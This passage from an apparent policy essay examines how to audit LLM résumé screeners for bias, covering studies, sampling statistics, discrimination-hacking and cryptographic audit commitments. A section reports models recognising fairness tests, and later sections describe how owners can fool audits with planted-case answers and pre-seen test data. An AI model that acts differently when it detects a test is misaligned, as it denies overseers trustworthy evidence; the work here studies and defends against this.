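Gao and colleagues' test used only a few lines of instructions. A real employer's instructions might describe the company, explain what it values and tell the model to be selective. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They varied the names on 111 real information technology résumés and told the models in every condition not to discriminate.

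With simple instructions, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. In other conditions, they told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across the realistic settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

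The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict and that testing each one separately would have missed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read Meta's company description and answered yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, then returned when they added the instruction to be selective. In that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone.

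A small bias in scores can cause a large gap in decisions if a selective employer sets the cut-off where many applicants score. Suppose a model adds two points to the score of applicants with a certain kind of name. If the employer accepts scores of 40 or more, and 1% of these applicants would otherwise fall less than two points short, the bias changes the decision for 1% of them. If the cut-off is 80 and 10% would fall less than two points short, the same bias changes the decision for 10%. An audit that uses a lower cut-off than the employer does can therefore pass a screener that would fail at the employer's real cut-off.

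The effect of the company descriptions is harder to explain. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused it, but similar gaps remained after they removed that language.

Reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the problem. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait. White-box access helped fix the problem. In four open models, the researchers found internal activity that tracked race and gender, and shifting it to a neutral value reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points.

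Two studies from 2026 partly retest these findings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumé collection but added job descriptions. All seven models showed at least one gap of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women or Black candidates that their stated reasoning mostly didn't mention. But the models were mainly from 2025, and Karvonen and Marks had already tested four of them.

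Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but with short prompts. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no racial gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

| Study | Conditions | Models | Racial gap in hiring decisions |
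|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Short prompt, yes or no | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | From 2.1 points favouring White applicants to 3.0 favouring Black applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks, simple | Résumé and anti-bias instructions | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Close to zero |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic | The same, with company details or a demand for selectivity | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Up to 12 points favouring Black applicants |
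| Arcuschin and colleagues | Résumé and job description | Seven, mainly from 2025 | About 3 to 5 points favouring Black applicants in five models |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Short prompt, yes or no | Five, from 2026 | None detected |

Neither 2026 study tested the newest models with company details added, so it is unknown whether those models would still fail in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks's setting wasn't fully realistic, since it typically left out the job description. Their results are a poor guide to how any particular screener behaves today, but they are good evidence that an auditor should test with the employer's actual instructions.

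### How the format changes the verdict

An auditor can ask a model to score one résumé, choose between two or rank several, and this choice alone can create what looks like severe discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés with hints of different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to choose a winner from each pair, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, because the models mostly picked whichever of two equally good candidates came first. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

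The position that helps a candidate varies between studies. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, roughly as much as the largest demographic effect they measured. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. No single correction would remove both biases, so an auditor has to test each pair in both orders.

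Roy and colleagues also checked whether screeners respond to qualifications. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, removing required skills from some and adding desirable skills to others. Scores out of 100 generally reflected the changes better than yes-or-no decisions did. For a software job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A screener that accepts nearly everyone will pass most fairness tests but be useless to the employer.

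The experiments showed no overall effect of names on the screeners' scores, although some individual pairs differed by 20 points or more. They also tested whether the screeners ignored instructions from people with no authority to change the rules. Clear permission rules helped some models more than others.

An audit's verdict can also depend on which output the auditor examines. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, but their job recommendations favoured management roles only slightly more for men.

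But the versions differed in their adjectives as well as in names, titles and pronouns. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's "empathetic". An auditor who changes several things at once can't tell which of them caused a gap. In a smaller test with identical adjectives, three of four models still gave a higher estimate with the male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert.

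Models that screen résumés can infer a candidate's background even when names are removed. Across all versions of Chen and Xiao's nameless résumés, the models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time from descriptions of activities and interests. These descriptions had little effect on scores, with average differences below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so the yes-or-no shortlisting test could hardly have detected discrimination.

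### When a model recognises the test

Models often recognise a bias test when they are given two résumés that differ only in the name. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) argues that such obvious pairs elicit the unbiased answers that models learned in training, while less obvious prompts can reveal bias that the pairs miss.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models recognize fairness tests by showing them earlier requests and asking what the requests were for. When all the candidates had identical qualifications, the models called the request a fairness test 89% of the time without any hint. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers mixed the names among résumés of varying quality. Asking a multiple-choice question raised it to 70%, but the question itself had suggested the answer, since models also gave that answer for 74% of requests that contained no racial comparison.

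The disguised tests didn't uncover a hidden racial bias in hiring. Even after 12,000 additional judgements, the average difference between Black and White candidates was less than 0.01 places in a ranking of four. Models often recognise tests, but this experiment neither shows nor rules out that this recognition conceals discrimination. Models ranked otherwise identical candidates equally whether they differed in race or only in a hobby, as a fair model would.

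Disguising the test is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort. The auditor can send the two copies of a résumé on different days, among ordinary applications and through the employer's normal system.

A finding of no bias also means little unless the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their method could by planting known disparities in their triage rankings. It measured a planted difference of 0.5 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish differences of 0.1 places or less from zero.

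### Recruiters who use the scores

The studies above test the model, but a recruiter often makes the next decision. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between candidates with and without advice from a racially biased AI. They selected candidates from each group at equal rates without the advice, but chose the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when they had it. The 90% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much a typical recruiter would follow a typical screener. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that human review will remove the screener's bias.

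Recruiters can also add bias. Suppose the screening model selects 120 of 400 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. That is 30% of each group, an impact ratio of 1.00. If recruiters then interview 60 of the 120 and nine of the 30, they interview 15% of all applicants from group A and 9% from group B. The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.60, a disparity that an audit of the model alone would miss.

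An auditor can measure the screener's influence on recruiters with a paired test, in which recruiters see the same application with either a high or a low score, assigned at random. The difference in how often they offer an interview is the effect of the score. Repeating the test for each group of applicants would show whether recruiters trust low scores more readily for some groups than for others. The auditor should use invented applications, so that no real person misses out on a job because of a false score.

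### A minimum test file for the résumé screener

The experiments give good support for testing the actual configuration and varying the format. The support for testing recruiters is thinner, but New York's audits show how little an employer has to disclose about what happens after the score. A minimum test file would contain:

1. **Configuration and access.** The model version, full instructions, job advertisements, output format and cut-off score, with a statement of what the auditor could inspect. The model's internals are optional.
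2. **Limits set in advance.** The largest acceptable gap for each test, which the DNA laboratories rarely stated for their software.
3. **Qualification tests.** Results for résumés with required skills removed, showing whether the scores and the decisions change.
4. **Disguised paired tests.** Results from the employer's real settings, including both counts of disagreeing pairs. The number of pairs should depend on the smallest gap worth detecting. The auditor should test names separately from other clues to background.
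5. **Changes of format.** The same tests with simpler instructions and, if the screener compares candidates, with the order reversed and ties allowed. The auditor reports every result, including the unfavourable ones.
6. **A planted bias.** Results from a copy of the screener with a known bias added, showing the smallest gap the test can find.
7. **Recruiter tests.** The effect of high and low scores on recruiters' decisions, alongside the selection rates before and after human review.
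8. **Checks on AI findings.** For every problem that an AI tool reported, the test the auditor used to reproduce it, or a note that the auditor couldn't.

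## What statistical theory requires of an audit's numbers

The résumé screener's impact ratio of 0.73 depends on just 22 selections from group B. Three more would have raised it to 0.83, and three fewer would have lowered it to 0.63. An audit standard must specify how the auditor should account for chance variation of this size, and what to conclude when the data are insufficient.

### The margin of error around 0.73

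If the auditor counted all 500 applicants, the ratio for those 500 has no sampling error. But the employer will use the screener on other applicants, and another 500 from the same source would probably have produced a different ratio. A standard should specify whether the audit covers only the applicants counted or also estimates the ratio for others, because that estimate needs a margin of error.

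The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, which treats halving and doubling as equally large changes. If the screener selects *s* of a group's *n* applicants, the variance of the logarithm of the selection rate is about 1/s − 1/n. (The rate *p* has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the logarithm divides this by p², which leaves (1 − p)/(np), or 1/s − 1/n.) The variances of the two groups add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error:

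√(1/22 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.203

The logarithm of 0.733 is −0.310. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.708 to 0.088, which converts back to ratios of 0.49 to 1.09. This is called a 95% interval because intervals calculated this way contain the true long-run ratio about 95% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with a screener that selects group B about half as often as group A, and with one that slightly favours group B.

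With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.064 and the interval narrows to 0.65–0.83. This range excludes equal treatment but still includes 0.8. An auditor could say confidently that the screener selects group B less often, but not that it fails the four-fifths rule in the long run.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of the legal and statistical literature, recommends using the logarithm for small samples and calculating with the ratio directly otherwise. The direct method gives a range of 0.44 to 1.03 for the 500 applicants and 0.64 to 0.83 for 5,000, where the logarithm gives almost the same range. A standard should still name one method, so that nobody chooses after seeing both results.

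The review also cites research from 1979 showing that strict use of the four-fifths rule raises many false alarms without catching much more real discrimination. With the screener's numbers, one group's selection rate would fall below 0.8 of the other's in about one audit in five, even if the screener selected 30% of both groups in the long run.

When the interval includes the limit, the standard has to give someone the benefit of the doubt. A small employer's screener will hardly ever pass if the whole interval must be above 0.8, or hardly ever fail if failing requires the whole interval to be below 0.8. Reporting "not determined", as the rewritten clause does, is more honest, but an employer could keep that result indefinitely. The standard should attach a consequence to it, such as extending the audit until enough people have applied.

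### How many applicants an audit needs

The auditor can work out the necessary number in advance by deciding how small a gap the audit must be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio *R*, the standard error can be at most |ln R| / 2.8, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (from the 95% interval) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). The table assumes that group A is four times as large as group B and has a selection rate of 30%.

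| True ratio to detect | Applicants needed from group B | Applicants needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,322 | 11,610 |
| 0.8 | 591 | 2,955 |
| 0.7 | 268 | 1,340 |
| 0.6 | 155 | 775 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 510 |

With 100 applicants from group B, the audit can reliably detect only a screener that selects them half as often as group A.

These figures are for showing that the groups' rates differ at all. Showing that their ratio is above or below a limit can take many more applicants. To show that a true ratio of 0.73 is below 0.8, the auditor would need about 21,400. Even if the groups' true rates were equal, the auditor would need about 2,300 applicants to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is above 0.8.

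Intersectional groups are the first to have too few people for a precise result, because the smallest group contributes most of the uncertainty. Group B accounts for 86% of the variance in the screener's result, so extra applicants from group A would barely help. If half of group B are women and the screener selects 11 of those 50, comparing them with 200 men from group A, 60 of them selected, gives the same ratio of selection rates, 0.73, but the interval widens to 0.42 to 1.29. For a group of ten with nobody selected, the interval formula fails because it requires dividing by zero. A screener that selects 30% of applicants from every group would still reject all ten about 3% of the time.

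New York lets auditors omit ratios for groups this small, but this hides the problem most from the groups with the least data. A better rule would require auditors to publish the counts, the interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Paired tests can add evidence, since an auditor can create as many pairs as the budget allows. However, they measure only how names and other planted clues affect the screener's results.

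### Choices the standard must fix in advance

An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. In US housing cases, lawyers often compare rejection rates and treat a ratio of 1.25 or more as a warning sign, because 1.25 is the reciprocal of the 0.8 threshold for selection rates. The screener rejects 78% of group B and 70% of group A, a ratio of 1.11, which passes the rule for rejections. The same decisions fail the rule for selections, because the screener selects 22% of group B and 30% of group A, a ratio of 0.73.

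The ratios also depend on the comparison group. New York's rules compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and a small group can have the highest rate by luck. If the screener also assessed ten people from a third group and selected five, group A's ratio would fall to 0.60 and group B's to 0.44, even though the screener treated both groups the same as before. Comparing each group with the largest one, or with everyone else combined, would give more stable ratios.

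Official support for any particular threshold is weakening. On July 31, the US Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule from federal personnel regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Courts have also long avoided a fixed statistical cut-off.

A longer time window brings in more applicants, but also more versions of the screener. Pooling employers brings in more still, and can create a gap that none of them has:

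| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer 2 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 0.43 |

Both employers treat the groups identically, but group B mostly applied to the more selective employer. Pooling can hide a real gap in the same way. The auditor should calculate a ratio for each employer and job first, then average the ratios with a standard method such as Mantel-Haenszel.

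The number of comparisons also needs a limit. New York's 23 groups produce 20 comparisons with a most-selected group. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, a fair tool would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure is different but well above 5%.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the 20 comparisons. It nearly doubles the number of applicants needed to detect a ratio of 0.8, and it lets an employer cheat by adding pointless comparisons, which makes disparities in the important ones harder to detect. A sensible compromise is to name a few main comparisons in advance, correct for those, and publish the rest as findings to check further.

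### How free choice produces a pass

Suppose the screener's true ratio is 0.73, it assesses 500 people a month, and the employer may choose which month to submit. The ratio will exceed 0.8 by chance in about one month in three. Over a year, the chance of at least one passing month is 99%, and the employer could publish that month's figures without falsifying anything.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call this kind of selection discrimination-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat analyses until one looks significant. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They then repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets.

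Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was the least fair of the four models on average, with a gap of about 20 percentage points against 9 to 11 for the others. But on one of the ten divisions, its gap was 6.7 points and it looked like the fairest. A company that preferred this model could report that division alone, and a careless company that tried only one division could report the same result by accident.

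The choice of place can mislead in the same way. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on one county and then applied them to a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. These demonstrations use old benchmark data, so they can't show how often companies do this. But they show that an auditor needs to see more than the result the auditee chose.

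US courts have traditionally required people who allege discrimination to show that a gap isn't an accident of the sample or the comparison group. Black and colleagues argue that companies claiming their systems are fair should have to meet the same requirement. They recommend that companies register their planned analysis in advance, record every analysis they run, and report confidence intervals. They also suggest that regulators test models on data the company hasn't seen, and replace those data regularly because developers can gradually adapt to a hidden test.

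Registering a plan isn't enough if the plan was chosen because it favors a pass. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and examining the spread of results. For the screener, an auditor could report the registered result alongside the ratios for each quarter, job and plausible comparison group. The pass is solid if nearly all the ratios are above the limit, but the reader should be suspicious if only the registered one is.

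### When fairness measures conflict

A standard has to choose a fairness metric because it can't demand that a system be fair on every measure. Suppose we knew which of the 500 applicants were truly qualified, and the screener made errors at the same rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Qualified | 200 | 30 |
| Qualified people selected | 100 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
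| Unqualified people selected | 20 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% |
| Selected people who are qualified | 83% | 68% |

The screener is fair by one measure, because the chance of selection doesn't depend on group, either among qualified people or among unqualified people. It fails on selection rates, which have a ratio of 0.73 between the groups. It also fails on the reliability of a selection, because a selected candidate from group B is more likely to be unqualified than one from the other group.

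Equalising one measure between groups can make another less equal. If the screener rejected four of the seven unqualified people it now selects from group B, 83% of those selected from each group would be qualified, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.60. If it instead selected eight more people from group B, the selection rates would be equal but the error rates would differ.

This isn't a quirk of the example. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the selection rate among qualified people and *f* the rate among unqualified people, the share of selected people who are qualified is:

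tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

If both groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *q*, this share must differ too, unless the screener never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

The dispute over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, centered on this conflict. ProPublica compared error rates, while the developer, Northpointe, defended the scores as equally reliable for each race. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) uses the case to show how a company could publish the measures its system passes and suppress the others, though it doesn't accuse either organization of bad faith.

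For hiring, I think selection rates should be the compulsory measure, because the employer already has the data. Calculating error rates requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which the employer almost never learns. Its records of who is "qualified" may also come from biased managers. For a tool that flags benefit claims, error rates make more sense, since investigators can check a random sample of unflagged claims. In either case, the standard should list the measures that every auditor must report, including those with no pass mark.

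No measure will identify the cause of a gap between groups. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a difference in error rates could come from discrimination or from an acceptable factor such as education, and that the usual measures can't distinguish the two.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

Most of these calculations assume that the auditor knows each applicant's group. The best source is usually the applicants themselves, but some won't answer, and those people may differ from the rest. Missing answers add uncertainty that a larger audit doesn't remove.

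In the earlier example, 20 applicants did not state their group, and the screener selected six of them. If each of the 20 belongs to group A or group B, both groups' selection rates depend on who belongs to which, and group B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.91. (The earlier range of 0.64 to 0.88 held group A's rate at 30%.) Adding the margin of error widens the range to 0.42 to 1.30. With ten times as many people in every category, the range would still be 0.55 to 1.02, compared with 0.65 to 0.83 if everyone had answered.

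An auditor can instead infer people's race or ethnicity from their surname and address, a method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 members of group B and three in 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the neighbourhood gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group B and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group A. The address therefore lowers the probability that the applicant belongs to group B from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one-third.

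Errors in such guesses tend to make a biased screener look fair. If the method assigns a random 10% of each group to the other, the people it labels as group B include 90 real members and 40 from group A. The selection rate rises to 24.5% for people labelled group B and is 29.8% for those labelled group A. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.73 to 0.82, so a screener that should fail the audit passes.

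Errors that aren't random can make the measured gap too large or too small. For example, if the method misses members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods, and the screener favours those people, the gap will look larger than it is.

A standard should therefore put self-reported data first and keep it inaccessible to the screener. Auditors could use inference for people who don't answer and publish the results with and without it. They could also test the inference method on those who do answer, which is better than using an error rate from a different population because it checks the method in the actual applicant pool. A validation study cited in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), for instance, looked at members of health plans.

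US employers are losing one reason to collect demographic data in a common format. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports, and it has since voted 2–1 to end the data collection after six decades (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports cover workers, so the vote doesn't directly remove data on applicants. But New York's audits take their racial and ethnic categories from these reports, so a new standard would be safer defining its own.

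### Colorado's unfinished insurance tests

Colorado has tried to write this kind of statistics into law for insurers. A 2021 statute addresses unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms, and the state's Division of Insurance released draft testing rules for life insurance in September 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

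The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* covered more than an impact ratio does. It had separate sections on estimating applicants' race and ethnicity, testing approval decisions, testing premiums and testing individual variables. Testing individual variables could help find the cause of a gap, for example by showing that one item of consumer data accounts for most of it.

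The Division hasn't adopted the tests. It extended its general rules on managing AI to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025, but Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) noted that the testing standards were still under consideration. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, an official bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026 confirms that insurers don't have to describe such testing in their annual reports until the Division adopts rules for it.

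The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have systems designed to correct racial discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Read literally, that duty depends on tests that don't yet exist. The rest of the regulation still applies, so insurers need policies and controls in the meantime.

The delay doesn't prove that legislators should avoid prescribing statistics, since New York had a working, if crude, calculation two years after passing its law. Colorado attempted a harder method that began with estimating race, and put nothing simpler in place in the meantime. A drafter could avoid that gap by requiring a basic comparison with published counts from the start and adding refinements later.

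### Why questions alone can't certify a system

All the statistics so far assume that the auditor has the system's real decisions. An auditor with black-box access has only the system's answers to test cases, and an owner who recognises those cases can use a fair model for them and an unfair one for everyone else.

An auditor may try to catch a dishonest owner by comparing the owner's answers with those of a plausible model for the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that an owner who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that are both plausible and fair. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the owner can answer them all in the same way. The auditor needs something the owner doesn't know, such as a private set of cases with reliable answers.

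A recent case suggests the risk is real. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

An owner who cheats on an audit may need to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number of changes is the part of the gap the owner must hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If a standard allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, the screener's owner would have to hide 3 of its 8 points. The smaller group has 100 members, so the owner would need to change only 3 of the 500 answers (0.03 × 100).

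The auditor can plant cases whose true answers are known. If the owner fails to recognise 80% of the planted cases, planting five would catch three changed answers only about 2% of the time, and planting fifty would catch them about 21% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the owner answer a much larger pool of cases and lock in the answers. The auditor then uses cryptography to read a random part of the pool without revealing which part. In their calculations on three datasets, the chance of detecting manipulation often roughly doubled, though it stayed very low where one group was only 8% of the pool. The doubling may be optimistic, because their theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for the owner to pass reliably, and an owner willing to take more risk could change fewer. The owner could also answer the whole pool with a fairer model, and only the planted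 cases would expose that.

An owner that answers honestly during an audit can still change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far an owner could later widen a gap without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. For the screener, their formula counts the 302 decisions whose reversal would widen the gap against group B: 280 rejections in group A and 22 selections in group B. If the auditor checks 200 of them, 102 remain unchecked. The owner could then widen the existing 8-point gap by at least 25.5 points (102 divided by the 400 people in the larger group).

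This is a worst case, in which the owner can change each decision separately. The ordinary models tested left less room for manipulation, and larger audits reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

### Tying the audit to the live system

The most practical remedy is to audit decisions the screener has already made about real people. The auditor, not the employer, draws the cases from the live logs, and the employer couldn't have known in advance which ones would be examined. For a screener, the auditor can often take every case in the period and avoid sampling.

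*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* warns that ordinary logs record only what the institution says happened, and that the institution can change old entries before an audit. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The employer runs each day's log through a mathematical function and publishes the resulting short code. The code reveals nothing about the applicants, but the employer can't later produce a different log that matches it.

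The same method can hold the vendor to one version of the model. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model before the audit, and the auditor reruns logged applications on the committed version to see whether the decisions match. The vendor must also record any random settings, because otherwise a language model might give different answers on the rerun even if the vendor hasn't changed it.

The vendor should commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test cases, and the auditor should not reuse those cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy but were less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked, but the owner had seen the test data before committing to a model and had designed the training data around them. Of the nine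 published schemes the paper reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable.

Vendors who refuse to reveal their models could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a model is true without disclosing the model. *OATH* (2024) ties these proofs to the answers a system gives its real users. *FairZK* (2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness property of a model with 47 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). A model of that size is large enough for many scoring tools but far smaller than the language models now used to read résumés. For those, letting an auditor rerun the model on the vendor's premises is more realistic.

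A commitment doesn't prevent incomplete records, because an employer could leave out some rejected applicants each day and commit to the rest. Applicants can help detect omissions, since they know that they applied and whether they heard back. If each applicant received a receipt number on applying, an auditor could ask a random sample of them for their numbers and check whether any are missing from the log.

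## What publishing audit results changes

Even when an auditor has complete logs and a sound method, the client may file the result away, as California's law on AI auditors permits. Publication should make the result harder to ignore, because customers, applicants and regulators can then react. The best-known evidence that companies fix the problems a public audit exposes comes from audits of 2017 and 2018 face-analysis software. This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't support strong conclusions on its own.

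### The companies that Gender Shades named

In February 2018 an uninvited audit called Gender Shades reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii often misjudged people's sex from photographs, most often for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test on the same photographs in August 2018, which added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not named.

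| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst- and best-served groups, 2017 | Same gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |
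| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

Amazon and Kairos are not a reliable control group, because nobody had measured them in 2017 and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also picked Kairos partly because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached it too. The named companies might also have released better versions in 2018 without any audit.

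A regulator could get much better evidence by randomizing when it publishes audits. Suppose it had audits of 40 vendors' screeners and published 20 of them, chosen at random, in January and the rest in July. If it retested all 40 in June, the difference in improvement between the two groups would estimate the effect of publication. The estimate would probably be too low, because vendors in the July group would expect publication and might improve their screeners before the retest.

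The fixes were also narrow. A company can repair only what an audit measured and leave related faults in place. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the different task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

The way the auditors notified the companies is worth copying, whatever caused the improvement. They sent the companies the paper, with the names removed, 52 days before the story reached the press. The companies could respond but could not stop publication, and the lead author presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones.

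### Who can act on a published result

Gender Shades reached software developers who could compare three products on one test and buy a different one. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window works similarly, because a diner can walk on to the next restaurant. A job applicant who reads a screener's audit usually can't choose a different screener.

Contracted audits are also easier to suppress than uninvited ones like Gender Shades. Some New York employers kept their bias audits private, and X changed auditors after receiving negative opinions. A publication rule can therefore improve systems but make audits worse if the auditee still chooses the auditor and can withhold the report with few consequences.

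### The case against publishing everything

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. This is a good reason to withhold a model's internals or a working method of attack, but not the screener's selection counts, which reveal very little about how the model works. A vendor might still want to hide the counts from competitors, but withholding them would keep buyers from comparing products.

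Publishing test cases would help anyone who wanted to game the next audit, as Meta reportedly did with Japanese regulators' search terms. The auditor can prevent most of this gaming by publishing the method, criteria and results but keeping the cases secret until it retires them. Outsiders can then check old cases for mistakes while the auditor uses new ones.

Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed can put other companies at risk. If the flaw is in a language model that fifty employers use for screening, naming it in one employer's report exposes the other forty-nine. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell in such cases, since the flaw affects every company that builds on the model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme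 for "coordinated flaw disclosures", adapted from software security. Software researchers typically notify whoever can fix a flaw, then publish after a set period. An AI audit standard could require auditors to do the same, provided it sets a fixed deadline for publication.

The hardest objection to answer is that publishing an audit exposes an employer to legal risk, which probably kept some New York employers from posting theirs. Under a voluntary scheme, publication puts employers that commissioned an audit at a disadvantage to those that never did. Requiring both the audit and its publication removes much of that disadvantage, but only if the regulator looks for employers that haven't published, which New York's regulator barely did.

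It might also help if a regulator reduced its fines for an employer that published a bad result promptly and fixed the cause. Extending that protection to lawsuits by applicants would go too far, because people the screener harmed would lose their claims and get only published audit results in return.

Auditors also need legal protection. At the same workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing protections for security testing don't clearly cover tests for bias or discrimination. Brundage and colleagues support "safe harbors", rules that shield good-faith testing from legal action. They would protect only testers who follow established best practices, and would design the rules to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

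### Giving different readers different versions

Most of these objections are about particular details, so they support withholding those details from some readers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a summarised or redacted report and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. For the résumé screener, the versions might look like this, with researchers added as another audience.

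| Reader | What they receive | What the auditor or employer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The conclusion, methods, counts, failures and limits | Applicants' data, test cases still in use, details of unfixed security flaws |
| Vetted researchers | Logs without names, read in a secure setting, and retired test cases | Applicants' identities, current test cases |
| The employer's managers and board | The full findings and the evidence behind them | Current test cases |
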